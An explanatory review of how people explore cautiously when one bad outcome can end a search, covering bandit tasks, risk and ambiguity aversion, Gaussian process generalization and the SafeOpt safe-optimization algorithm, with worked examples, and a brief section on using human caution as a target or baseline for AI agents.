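# How people explore cautiously, and what AI agents could borrow

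## Exploring when one bad outcome ends the search

Cautious exploration means searching unfamiliar options for good ones while avoiding any outcome that would end the search or do lasting harm. Psychologists, economists, students of animal behaviour and computer scientists all study it. The shared difficulty is that people learn what an option is like by trying it, which can itself cause the harm. In *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, a review of how animals and machines learn safely, Mahajan and Seymour (2026) call this the survivor's dilemma, because learning from experience requires making mistakes, some of which prevent any further learning.

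Schulz, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization and Search in Risky Environments*, illustrate the problem with a cook whose parents are on their way for a surprise visit. The cook wants to serve something they have never eaten and has a few hours to try out combinations of ingredients. Most failures waste a few minutes and some food, but some combinations may be inedible or even poisonous, and swallowing a poisonous one would end the search. The same problem arises when choosing a restaurant (food poisoning), buying a second-hand car (a dud) or looking for a shorter way home (dangerous ground).

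### Bandit tasks and two kinds of exploration

Researchers study such choices in the laboratory with bandit tasks, in which a person repeatedly picks one of several options with initially unknown payoffs. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. Payoffs usually vary from pick to pick, so one try isn't enough to tell how good an option is. At each pick, the person can exploit, by taking the option that looks best so far, or explore, by trying a less familiar one to learn about its payoffs. Exploring gives up a payoff the person could have counted on, but someone who only exploits may never find the better option.

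Working out the best possible balance is computationally intractable in most cases, as Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, point out. People get by with simpler methods. In directed exploration, a person favours an option because they know less about it. In random exploration, a person's choices become more variable, so that they sometimes pick an option that looks worse and learn something by accident. Wang and Wilson put both into one equation for a choice between a left and a right option:

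ΔQ = ΔR + A·ΔI + b + n

Here ΔR is the difference between the average payoffs seen so far, ΔI marks which option the person has tried less often, b is a habitual preference for one side, and n is noise. The person picks the right-hand option when ΔQ is positive. The size of A measures directed exploration, and the spread of n measures random exploration.

Their 65 participants made four picks under instruction and then either one free pick or six. On the first free pick, both A and the noise were larger when six picks remained. Information is worth more to someone who still has time to use it. For example, a visitor leaving town tomorrow goes back to the restaurant they like, while one staying longer tries the new place. The variability called "random exploration" may not be entirely random, though. Wang and Wilson secretly gave people each choice twice and, from the consistency of their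 answers, attributed at least 14% of this variability to the way people processed what was on the screen.

Bandit tasks describe people in general better than they describe any particular person. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave three common versions to 236 people and tested 175 of them again six weeks later. People's scores for directed exploration in one task correlated at most 0.39 with their scores in another, and the scores were not very stable over the six weeks.

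### Four situations

In the tasks described so far, a bad pick loses one small payoff, and a few good picks make up for it. "Cautious exploration" covers this situation and three harsher ones.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observe that nearly all the mathematics of sequential choice assumes that every error is recoverable. In bandit problems, this assumption is usually a limit on how bad one payoff can be. With that limit, a learner can try everything and still recover, and standard algorithms do begin by picking each option at least once. If some options were deadly, a learner following that rule would try those too. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, trace the problem to the use of a single running total for reward and punishment. Later gains can always cancel early losses in such a total, but an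 animal killed by an early loss gets no later gains.

In the task that Schulz and colleagues designed, a payoff below a marked line ends the round. The participant loses that payoff and the chance to earn anything on the remaining picks. In two older tasks, one bad outcome also ends a round of play. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump adds money but may burst an on-screen balloon. In the Columbia Card Task, people turn over cards for gains until a loss card stops the trial. A burst wipes out the money already earned on that balloon, whereas a payoff below the line in Schulz and colleagues' task leaves earlier earnings intact.

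Even small losses can be dangerous when they drain a limited reserve. Korn and Bach (2015), in *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making*, gave players one or two energy points and a choice between two places to forage. Each day cost one point, and a player who reached zero "starved" and earned nothing from that trial. If a place yields three points with a probability of 40% and otherwise nothing, a player who arrives with two points and stays three days starves only if the first two days both fail, a chance of 36%. With one point, the chance rises to 60%, because a single failure on the first day is enough. The players could see all the odds, so the task involves guarding a reserve but not learning about unknown options.

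An active threat moves, so a place that was safe a moment ago may not be safe now. In *The diminishing returns of distance*, Howlett, Simmons and colleagues (2026) had people steer a farmer around a grid of 25 fields, harvesting as they went, while a wolf moved on the same grid. In some games the wolf tended to close in on the farmer. If the wolf caught the farmer, the game ended and the player lost every point earned in it. The player therefore had to weigh food against distance from the wolf again on every turn.

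Mahajan and Seymour distinguish safe exploration, which concerns dangers outside the body such as wolves and poisonous dishes, from self-preservation, which concerns the body's internal condition, such as its energy reserve. They add that current theories rarely handle both together.

All the laboratory versions share the weakness that a participant who starves, meets the wolf or crosses the line loses a little money and starts again a moment later. How well these experiments predict behaviour when the ruin is real remains an open question.

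### A ten-trial example

Suppose a round has 10 trials and a known option yields 6 per trial, or 60 in all. An untried option has a 10% chance of being bad. If it is bad, the first try yields nothing and ends the round, but the explorer keeps any earlier earnings. Otherwise, it yields x every time it is tried. How large must x be for the explorer to break even on average?

If the explorer tries it once on trial 1 and then goes back to the known option, a successful try is followed by nine payments of 6. Breaking even requires

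0.9 × (x + 54) = 60,

which gives x ≈ 12.7, more than twice what the known option pays. On trial 10 the explorer has already banked 54 and stands to lose only the last 6. The condition shrinks to 0.9x = 6, or x ≈ 6.7. In general, with n trials left (counting the present one), a single try must pay 6 + 2n/3. Each trial still to come adds two thirds of a point to the price, because the try puts that trial at risk as well.

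If the explorer can instead keep the new option for all ten trials when it is safe, then 0.9 × 10x = 60, and x ≈ 6.7 is again enough. The danger on trial 1 is the same as before, but the benefit now comes ten times instead of once.

A bad option therefore loses more points when tried early, 60 on trial 1 but only 6 on trial 10. A good option is also worth more when found early. If x is 8 and the explorer keeps using the option, trying it on trial 1 raises the expected total from 60 to 72, while waiting until trial 10 raises it to 61.2. In an ordinary bandit task, having many trials left is a reason to explore. Here it increases both the possible loss and the possible gain, and whether to explore early depends largely on whether the explorer can keep using a good option.

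Real explorers do not know x in advance, which strengthens the case for trying early. Suppose a safe option is equally likely to pay 2 or 9. Its average of 5.5 is below the known 6, but someone who tries it on trial 1, keeps it if it pays 9 and drops it if it pays 2 can expect 65.7 points. With these numbers, trying is worthwhile on any of the first eight trials but not on the last two. If the chance of a bad option rises above about 18%, trying is not worthwhile even on trial 1.

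Much therefore depends on the 10%. The example supplies that number, but an explorer has to get it from somewhere. Liaw and Plaut describe an extreme case, the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one of two options is boundlessly good, the other is boundlessly bad, and there is no way to tell beforehand which is which. No method does better than guessing. Any guarantee of safe learning therefore needs a further assumption, and Liaw and Plaut assume that similar situations have similar payoffs.

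### Risk, loss and uncertainty aversion

The arithmetic above used only averages. Even a person with no dislike of risk should turn down a single try on trial 1 for anything less than 12.7, so cautious behaviour is not by itself a sign of an aversion. Three different aversions can add to the caution, and everyday speech tends not to distinguish them.

Risk aversion is a preference for less variable payoffs when the odds are known. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a choice between $5.90 for certain and an even chance of $15 or nothing. The gamble pays $7.50 on average, but only 39% took it.

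Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. In the usual formula, a gain of x has the value x^ρ and a loss of x has the value −λx^ρ. The exponent ρ reflects attitude to risk, and a λ above 1 indicates loss aversion. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955. If ρ is 1, a person with that λ would risk losing $12 on a coin flip only if they could win at least about $23.

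In the sample that Chapman and colleagues studied, 60% of people accepted an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, although the bet loses money on average. Only 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh accepted it. Chapman and colleagues think their results differ from earlier work most likely because earlier studies relied on students and laboratory volunteers. They also note that some of those studies never offered an unfavourable bet, so participants had no chance to accept one. Their result makes it unsafe to assume that loss aversion is nearly universal in humans. It also separates loss aversion from risk aversion, since the same population was risk averse when no loss was possible.

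Uncertainty aversion, often called ambiguity aversion, is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. The standard demonstration comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue tokens, and another holds 100 red and blue tokens in an unknown mixture. People asked to bet on red tend to choose the urn with the known mixture. A suspicion that the other urn is short of red could explain that choice, but it can't explain why someone would also prefer the known urn when betting on blue, because the other urn cannot be short of both colours. Ellsberg argued that no set of probabilities explains such choices, and that reasonable people make them deliberately.

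In *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) conclude from their review that attitudes to risk and to unknown odds are not interchangeable. They can even be opposite. *Comparing descriptive and theoretical models of decision-making under uncertainty* reports that participants were risk averse on average but would pay slightly more for a lottery when more of the information about it was missing.

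A cook who refuses an unfamiliar mushroom might have any of these attitudes, or might simply have weighed a missed dinner against the chance of poisoning. One way to tell is to change the situation, for example by giving the cook the exact odds of poisoning. This should reassure a cook who dislikes unknown odds, even if the odds are no better than the cook had guessed, but not a cook who was worried about the size of the loss.

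### Two uses for AI agents

An autonomous AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, without a person approving each one. It faces the same problem because it works with unfamiliar tools and systems, where some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database, can't be undone. For settings like this, Liaw and Plaut recommend pessimism under uncertainty, meaning that an agent without enough evidence should prefer doing nothing to taking a risky action. The drawback is that the task stays undone and, in their model, an agent that abstains learns nothing about what would have happened.

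Developers could use human caution as a behavioural target by deliberately training or building agents to show it. An agent might, for example, stay close to options that have already proved safe. Researchers could also use human results as a human baseline for an AI system on the same task. For instance, they might compare the share of rounds that people end by crossing a threshold with the share that an agent ends that way.

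These uses need different evidence. A behavioural target has to be worth copying, and human caution isn't always worth copying. Schulz and colleagues note that people typically explore too little in the balloon task. A baseline can be useful even when people perform poorly, provided that they and the AI system worked under the same conditions.

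## How generalization marks out which options are safe

If similar situations have similar payoffs, as Liaw and Plaut assume, an explorer can judge an option before trying it. A cook who has eaten a stew without harm has good reason to trust the same stew with a little more thyme, but much less reason to trust one made with a different mushroom. To use this assumption, the cook has to know how much one good experience reveals about a new stew, and how much doubt remains, depending on how similar the two stews are. Gaussian process regression quantifies both. Psychologists use it to model how people generalize, and engineers use it to tune machines without breaking them.

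### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process gives every option, tried or untried, a predicted payoff and an uncertainty. It starts from a measure of similarity between options, called the kernel. Schulz and colleagues use

k = exp(−d²/λ),

where d is the distance between two options. The distance may be literal, such as the number of squares between two cells of a grid, or it may stand for a difference in ingredients. The value k is the correlation between the two payoffs in the model. It is 1 for identical options and falls towards 0 as they become less alike.

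The length-scale λ (unrelated to the λ of loss aversion) sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. With λ = 1, two options have a correlation of 0.37 at a distance of 1 and almost none at a distance of 2. With λ = 4, the correlations are 0.78 and 0.37. Because the formula squares the distance, quadrupling λ only doubles the distance over which each experience generalizes. Other papers write the kernel as exp(−d²/2λ²), so a length-scale of 1 in those papers corresponds to λ = 2 here.

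Before the first trial, the model makes the same prediction for every option, for example a mean of 0 with a variance of 1. Suppose someone then tries one option and receives a payoff y without any noise. For another option with similarity k to the first, the prediction becomes

mean m = k·y, variance s² = 1 − k².

An option nearly identical to the tried one gets a prediction close to y, with very little uncertainty. For an option far from the tried one, k is close to 0 and the prediction stays at its starting value.

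With several trials and noisy payoffs, the formulas need matrices:

m = k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y, s² = 1 − k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k\*.

Here y lists the payoffs so far, k\* lists the similarities between the new option and each tried one, K holds the similarities among the tried options, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. Including K prevents double counting, since two nearly identical trials provide little more information than one. The formula for the variance does not include y, so uncertainty depends on which options the explorer has tried, not on their payoffs. For example, a run of good payoffs in one corner does nothing to reduce the uncertainty about the opposite corner.

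### Evidence from searches without danger

*Generalization guides human exploration in vast decision spaces* (Wu, Schulz and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people search this way when nothing can end the search. The first experiment, with 81 people, arranged the options in a line. The second and third, with 80 people each, used a grid of 121 squares and allowed an average of 30 picks per round. Nearby squares had similar payoffs. In the third experiment, the payoffs came from records of real fields of barley, lemons, sweet corn and other crops.

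The researchers compared a Gaussian process with a model that learns about each option separately and so has no reason to prefer one untried square to another. To turn predictions into choices, they used several rules, including the upper-confidence-bound rule, which scores each option as

UCB = m + β·s.

β sets the size of the bonus for uncertainty. With β = 0.5, roughly the value estimated for people, an option with a predicted payoff of 48 and a standard deviation of 10 scores 53, which beats the 52 scored by an option with a predicted payoff of 50 and a standard deviation of 4. Favoring uncertain options in this way is the directed exploration described in the previous section.

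The Gaussian process with this rule predicted people's choices best. To check that their method could tell the models apart, Wu and colleagues also applied it to simulated players. In the first experiment, it correctly classified 71 of 81 players who did not generalize but only 41 of 81 who did. The method therefore often missed generalization but was unlikely to produce false positives. In the second experiment, which used grids, it recognized 77 of 80 players who generalized, so the evidence from that experiment is clearer.

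People also tended to pick squares close to their last pick, and in the grid experiments the models predicted choices better when they included this habit. People do this even when there is nothing to fear, so staying close to a known option is not by itself a sign of caution.

The model also fits other groups and other kinds of similarity. Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, found that it predicted choices best in a comparison across age groups. *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps* reports that people generalized equally far whether options differed in location or in more abstract features, which matters for the cook because dishes differ in features rather than location. In the abstract version, however, people explored less out of uncertainty and more at random.

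People generalized less than the payoffs justified. Converted to the scale used here, the length-scales that Wu and colleagues estimated were close to 1 in both "rough" and "smooth" environments, where the true values were 2 and 8, respectively. In simulations, generalizing too little could even raise payoffs in the first few trials.

In *Environment-sensitive generalization and exploration strategies*, Goetmaeckers, Wu and colleagues had 274 participants search for truffles on grids of 225 squares in two forests, one with smooth payoffs and one with rough. People generalized further in the smooth forest, where the payoffs of squares five apart had a correlation of 0.95, than in the rough one, where the correlation was 0.04. The earlier experiments had less contrast, with that correlation close to zero in both kinds of environment, which may be why people treated them alike.

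At the end of the third experiment, Goetmaeckers and colleagues showed participants grids with only two squares open and asked them to predict the payoff of a third. Participants couldn't tell from two payoffs how smooth the grid was, but the background showed which forest it belonged to. Their predictions followed the payoff of the nearest open square more closely when the background showed the smooth forest. They had learned how far to generalize in each forest and recalled it when they saw the background.

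Not everyone adapted, though. The estimated length-scales fell into two clusters, and people who generalized more strongly tended to earn slightly less (a correlation of −0.21). The individual estimates were also unstable, with a correlation between odd and even rounds as low as about 0.28.

### SafeOpt step by step

The upper-confidence-bound rule favours uncertain options, which is dangerous when one bad payoff ends the search. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the SafeOpt algorithm for such cases. One example in the paper is choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad setting can be painful. Schulz and colleagues later compared people's choices with the sets of options that SafeOpt computes.

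The original algorithm needs a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply payoffs can change from one option to the next. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) removed this requirement in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, and the psychologists adopted their version. The steps below apply it to a small example in which an explorer has tried one option and received a noise-free payoff of 2. The prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1, λ is 1 and the safety threshold is 0.

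1. Compute a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate for every option, l = m − 3s and u = m + 3s. If the model is right, a payoff falls below l only about 0.13% of the time.

2. Find the safe set, which contains every option whose l is at or above the threshold. In the example this requires 2k − 3√(1 − k²) ≥ 0, so k must be at least √(9/13), or 0.83. Solving for the distance gives a safe radius of about 0.43√λ, which is 0.43 for λ = 1.

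3. Within the safe set, find the maximizers, the options that could still turn out to be the best. An option qualifies if its u is at least as high as the highest l of any option. The highest l here is 2, from the option already tried. An option at the edge of the safe set might pay as much as 3.33, so it qualifies.

4. Find the expanders, also within the safe set. For each safe option, pretend that it has just paid its optimistic estimate u, recompute the model, and count how many options outside the safe set would now qualify as safe. An option is an expander if the count is greater than zero.

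5. From all the options that are maximizers, expanders or both, try the one with the widest gap between u and l. Add the result to the data and return to step 1.

In the example, the widest gap is at the edge of the safe set, 0.43 from the tried option. If trying the edge option gives the predicted payoff of 1.66, the safe set on that side grows to about 0.81. The edge option is then neither a maximizer, because another option has a payoff of 2, nor an expander, because a second noise-free trial of it would add no information.

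The psychologists' papers print step 4 differently. Schulz and colleagues and *Better safe than sorry* (Schulz, Huys and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the same study, both define expanders as safe options with a count "≥ 0". A count can't be negative, so this would make every safe option an expander, even one that the explorer already knows exactly. Sui and colleagues and Berkenkamp and colleagues both print "> 0". The psychologists also describe expanders as options likely to enlarge the safe set, and they report separate statistical effects for safe options and expanders, which they could not have estimated if the two sets had been identical. The "≥" is therefore almost certainly a misprint that did not affect the analysis.

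Expanders are needed because the best option may lie beyond a stretch of mediocre ones. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that applies the upper-confidence-bound rule inside the safe set, using 100 simulated payoff functions with 100 starting points each. The simpler method sometimes got stuck because it didn't try low-payoff options, even when trying them would have shown better ones to be safe. SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable payoff on average.

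They also ran the methods on film ratings and on recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal injuries. For one viewer who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, the unrestricted rule's fourth recommendation was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the viewer had rated below the threshold. SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the threshold. Across both datasets, SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe choices.

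### When the length-scale is wrong

The safe radius in the example depends on the payoff, which the explorer observes, as well as on λ, which the explorer has to assume. A payoff of 1 instead of 2 would shrink the radius to 0.23√λ, and a payoff of 4 would extend it to 0.71√λ. The explorer can infer little about the neighbours of an option that barely clears the threshold.

Suppose one explorer assumes a λ of 1 and another assumes 4.43, the median that Schulz and colleagues estimated for participants in their first experiment. Both have seen the same payoff of 2.

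| Distance from tried option | Prediction, λ = 1 | Pessimistic estimate, λ = 1 | Prediction, λ = 4.43 | Pessimistic estimate, λ = 4.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.92 | 1.09 | 1.98 | 1.58 |
| 0.4 | 1.70 | 0.13 | 1.93 | 1.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | −1.80 | 1.67 | 0.01 |
| 2.0 | 0.04 | −2.96 | 0.81 | −1.93 |

The second explorer's safe radius is 0.90, so an option 0.9 away barely counts as safe, and the explorer puts the chance of its payoff falling below the threshold at 0.13%. If the true λ is 1, the payoff there has a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.90, and it falls below the threshold about 16% of the time. The explorer has followed a cautious rule correctly but still runs more than 100 times the risk they expect.

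The opposite mistake does much less harm. An explorer who assumes λ is 1 when it is actually 4.43 at first rejects good options between 0.43 and 0.90 away, but can still reach them in small steps. If payoffs match predictions, a trial at 0.43 and another at 0.81 are enough to bring an option 0.9 away into the safe set. The wide generalizer therefore saves two trials, but risks a 16% chance of ending the search if the true λ is 1. When nothing can end the search, generalizing too far or too little loses only some payoff.

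The explorer also can't infer λ from the first result. A single payoff of 2 is equally probable under every length-scale, because λ only affects how payoffs at different options relate. The first step away from a known option therefore relies on an assumption about λ that the explorer already held. That assumption may come from experience in similar places, as it did for the truffle hunters who recognized a forest, but it will mislead the explorer if the new place only looks similar.

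### What the guarantee assumes

Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability as high as the user chooses, SafeOpt never tries an option whose true average payoff is below the threshold. With the same probability, it eventually finds an option close to the best one it can reach safely. Both results depend on several conditions.

The explorer must start with at least one option known to be safe. SafeOpt assumes that this starting point is safe and cannot check it in advance.

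The kernel must suit the payoffs, and the user must know a limit on their RKHS norm, which measures how sharply they vary relative to the kernel. The original version also needs the Lipschitz constant. A sudden drop in the payoffs can break these conditions. For example, some poisonous mushrooms look almost exactly like edible ones, so a cook who judges similarity by appearance would place them well inside the safe set.

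The user must also know how large the noise can be. If the payoff of 2 in the example came with a noise variance of 0.1, the safe radius would shrink from 0.43√λ to 0.35√λ. With a noise variance of 1, even the option already tried would fail the test in step 2. Someone who mistakes noisy payoffs for exact ones will therefore include too many options in the safe set.

Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee applies to average payoffs. In Schulz and colleagues' task, however, a round ends if the payoff actually received, noise included, falls below the threshold. An option whose average lies exactly on the threshold satisfies the theorem but would end the round about half the time.

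The bounds in the proof are also far wider than the ones researchers use in practice. For ten trials, a 5% chance of failure and a noise variance of 0.1, the formula gives bounds of more than 200 standard deviations. With bounds that wide, the safe set would hardly extend beyond the starting point. Berkenkamp and colleagues and Schulz and colleagues both used 3 standard deviations, which makes the method practical, but the proof no longer covers it.

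The guarantee also doesn't cover good options that lie beyond a band of bad ones. If every path from the known dishes to a superb one leads through poisonous recipes, no safe method will find it. Sui and colleagues therefore judge their algorithm against the best safely reachable option, not the best option overall.

### Safe optimization since 2015

Berkenkamp and colleagues took the method from recorded data to a real flying robot with four rotors. They began with a controller that was safe but performed poorly and let the algorithm adjust its settings. They suggest setting the threshold at, for example, 95% of the starting controller's performance, because an unstable controller would score far lower. The robot's performance improved without a failure during the experiments.

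SafeOpt uses trials to explore the whole boundary of the safe set, including parts that have no bearing on where the best option is. The method in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) first lets an ordinary algorithm that ignores safety propose an option. If the option is already in the safe set, the method tries it. If not, it runs safe trials that bear on that option until it can approve or exclude it. In the paper's experiments, this method needed considerably fewer trials than earlier ones.

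SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimization, a family of methods that use a probabilistic model to find good settings in few trials. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) review 110 studies that applied these methods to physical hardware. They describe safe Bayesian optimization as influential in robotics, but note that the field has no standard test problems for comparing methods.

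Recent papers relax some of the conditions in the original proof. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) replaces the usual assumption about noise with the assumption that the noise can be sampled directly, but still requires a known RKHS norm. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) extends the approach to several agents whose payoffs change over time. It doesn't need the Lipschitz constant, but still requires a safe starting point and a known upper bound on the norm.

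That bound is the hardest condition to meet in practice because it describes the function the user is trying to learn. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) addresses how to estimate the norm from samples. Users could then calculate the bound instead of guessing it, although a safe explorer can collect samples only from the region already thought to be safe.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to agents whose actions change the situation they face next. It also assumes a known kernel, a known bound on the norm and a safe start.

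## What people do when they must stay above a threshold

SafeOpt is a method for engineers, and people might search quite differently. To test this, Schulz and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants looked for high payoffs while trying to stay above a threshold. They compared the participants' choices with the sets of options SafeOpt computes and with four simpler rules.

### The two experiments

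Participants in both experiments came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In the first experiment, 61 people moved a slider to one of 21 positions on a line and received a payoff between 0 and 10. Neighbouring positions tended to have similar payoffs. A red line across the screen marked the threshold. Each person played nine rounds of up to 10 picks, with a new pattern of payoffs in each round. At the start of each round, the computer revealed the payoff of one position, chosen at random from those above the threshold.

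A payoff below the line earned nothing and ended the round. Participants had to answer four questions about the rules correctly before they could begin. The researchers divided them into six groups with different levels of danger. In the safest group, 55% of the options lay below the line, and in the most dangerous group 80% did. Participants could see the line but did not know these percentages.

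In the second experiment, 62 people clicked on the squares of an 11 by 11 grid, with payoffs between 0 and 100. Everyone played five risky rounds, in which a payoff below 50 ended the round, and five risk-free rounds, in which it did not. A label on the screen showed the kind of round. Each round again began with one revealed square that paid more than 50. Because the same people played both kinds of round, the researchers could see how the threshold changed a person's choices.

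Each experiment took about 12 minutes and paid $1, plus a bonus of up to $1 that depended on the score. The published bonus rates do not fit that limit. In a 2017 preprint of the study, Schulz and colleagues give the rate for the first experiment as nine cents per point, so a typical participant would reach the limit after two picks. The rate makes sense if they multiplied it by the average payoff per pick, which was 6.21 points, for a bonus of 56 cents. The stated rate for the second experiment was one cent for every 10 points, so a participant earning 60 points per pick would reach the limit in about 17 picks. If that rate and the limit both applied, falling below the threshold after that would have cost the participant nothing. If the bonus instead grew over the whole session, losing an entire round cost about 11 cents at most.

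### Survival and scores

People lasted much longer than they would have by choosing at random. The difference was 2.9 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.0 in the risky rounds of the second. But random choice is easy to beat. With 55% of the options below the line, a random player makes 1.8 picks on average, including the one that ends the round, and with 80% below the line only 1.25. A better comparison would be a player who picks the revealed option every time. In the second experiment, this player would finish nearly every round without exploring at all, because the payoff of a square varied by only about one point from pick to pick.

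Some evidence suggests that people did more than stay put. Payoffs tended to rise during a round, with an average correlation between pick number and payoff of 0.20 in the first experiment and 0.10 in the risky rounds of the second. Some of this rise may be because some rounds ended early. Rounds with a high starting payoff and many safe neighbours were more likely to reach the tenth pick, so late picks come disproportionately from easy rounds.

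The level of danger made no detectable difference in the first experiment. Its correlation was 0.06 with people's scores and −0.08 with the distance between successive picks. Schulz and colleagues suggest that people may become equally cautious as soon as there is any threshold. With 61 participants, however, a correlation of 0.06 is compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.3, so this remains uncertain. Raising the threshold also improves the starting option. When 80% of the options are unsafe, the starting option comes from the best fifth, so even a player who never moves earns more per pick. People could therefore have searched differently at different levels of danger and still earned the same scores.

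In the second experiment, people scored 1.24 standard deviations higher in risky rounds than in risk-free ones, even though they could have played the risk-free rounds as if the threshold were still there. This was partly because they explored more widely in risk-free rounds. Their first pick in a risk-free round typically scored much lower than the square they had been shown, and their scores did not improve detectably afterwards.

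The scoring also favours risky rounds. In *Better safe than sorry*, the 2016 version of the study, Schulz and colleagues note that the threshold cuts off low scores, which raises the average. If payoffs were spread evenly from 0 to 100, someone clicking at random would average 50 in a risk-free round and 75 on the picks that counted in a risky round, even though they would soon be out. Higher scores per pick are therefore weak evidence that danger makes people search better.

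### Safe options, maximizers and expanders

For every pick, Schulz and colleagues worked out which options were in SafeOpt's safe set, which were maximizers (safe options that could still turn out to be the best) and which were expanders (safe options that, if tried, would probably show that more options were safe). They used the true length-scale and a margin of 3 standard deviations. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much being in each set changed the odds that a person would pick an option.

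| Set | Experiment 1: coefficient | Experiment 1: odds multiplied by | Experiment 2: coefficient | Experiment 2: odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.85 | 2.3 | 1.85 | 6.4 |
| Maximizer | 0.82 | 2.3 | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| Expander | −0.44 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 1.1 |

Maximizers and expanders are also safe options, so the effects combine. In the first experiment, the coefficients imply that a typical participant had a 2.4% chance of picking any particular option outside the safe set. The chance was 5.4% for a safe option that was neither a maximizer nor an expander, 11.5% for one that was only a maximizer, and 7.7% for one that was both. Choosing at random would give each option a 4.8% chance.

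Only part of the safe-set effect is caution. In the second experiment, the effect was smaller by 0.61 in risk-free rounds. If the regression treats the risky rounds as the baseline, as the published description suggests, the effect in risk-free rounds was still 1.24, two thirds of its size in risky rounds. This is probably because an option with a good chance of paying more than 50 also attracts someone who only cares about points.

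The results only partly support Schulz and colleagues' conclusion that people's behaviour aligned well with safe optimization. SafeOpt relies on expanders, lesser-known options that could enlarge the safe set, but people avoided them in the first experiment and hardly favoured them in the second. The researchers acknowledge that participants mostly ignored these options. They also used SafeOpt only to sort options into sets, so they did not compare how well the full algorithm and other models predicted people's choices.

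Skipping expansion may have been sensible in rounds of only ten picks. An expander often yields a lower reward than the best known option. Its benefit comes from later picks in the newly opened region, and a short round leaves few of those. A person with 100 picks would lose much more by staying in the first good region they found, but the experiments did not include rounds that long.

Another complication is that the researchers computed the sets with the true length-scale, which participants did not know. Someone who believed that payoffs changed more gradually would have considered more options safe. To that person, an option at the edge of the computed safe set might have looked like an ordinary safe option that would reveal nothing about the options beyond it.

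### Four choice rules

The regression describes which options people favoured. To describe how a person might arrive at a pick, Schulz and colleagues compared four rules. Each one gives every option a score based on its predicted payoff m and its uncertainty s:

- Upper confidence bound: m + β·s. Uncertainty earns a bonus, as in the searches without danger described earlier.
- Lower confidence bound: m − β·s. Uncertainty carries a penalty.
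- Probability of improvement: Φ((m − m⁺)/s), the chance of beating the best option found so far, whose predicted payoff is m⁺.
- Probability of being safe: Φ((m − h)/s), the chance of landing above the threshold h.

The function Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. An option whose predicted reward is exactly at the threshold has a Φ(0) = 50% probability of being safe, and one whose predicted reward is 3 standard deviations above it has a Φ(3) = 99.87% probability.

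The rules can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose the threshold is 5, β is 1, and a person has tried option A several times. Option B is close to A, and option C is far away.

| Option | m | s | Upper bound | Lower bound | Probability of improvement | Probability of being safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 50% | 99.99997% |
| B | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 84% | 99.87% |
| C | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 40% | 60% |

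The upper confidence bound is highest for C, the gamble. The lower confidence bound and the probability of improvement are both highest for B. The probability-of-being-safe rule scores A highest, even though B is expected to yield one point more and is almost as safe.

People do not follow any rule perfectly, so the researchers used the softmax formula to convert the scores into choice probabilities. The chance of picking an option is proportional to exp(score/τ). When τ, the "temperature", is low, the person nearly always picks the option with the top score. Raising it makes choices more random.

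They compared the rules using cross-validation, which keeps a flexible model from winning merely by fitting noise. For each participant, they estimated the parameters from all rounds but one, then predicted the picks in the remaining round, repeating this until they had predicted every round. They did this separately for the risky and risk-free rounds.

A pseudo-R² measured each model's accuracy, from 0 for random guessing to 1 for predicting every pick with certainty. With 21 options, a value of 0.3 would mean that the model gave people's actual picks a typical probability of 12%, compared with 5% for guessing. The most accurate rule can therefore still leave most of a person's individual picks unexplained.

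The probability-of-being-safe rule predicted people's choices best whenever there was a threshold. In the first experiment, it beat the other rules by 0.80 standard deviations when combined with a Gaussian process and by 0.73 when combined with a model that learns about each option separately. In the risky rounds of the second experiment, its advantage was 0.43. In the risk-free rounds, the four rules did about equally well with a Gaussian process.

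This contrast is the study's best evidence that people adapt to danger, because it compares the same people on the same kind of grid. The estimated temperature also differed, at 0.11 in risky rounds and 0.27 in risk-free ones. At 0.11, the model predicts that a person will pick a certainly safe option 94 times as often as one with an even chance of being safe, compared with only 6 times as often at 0.27.

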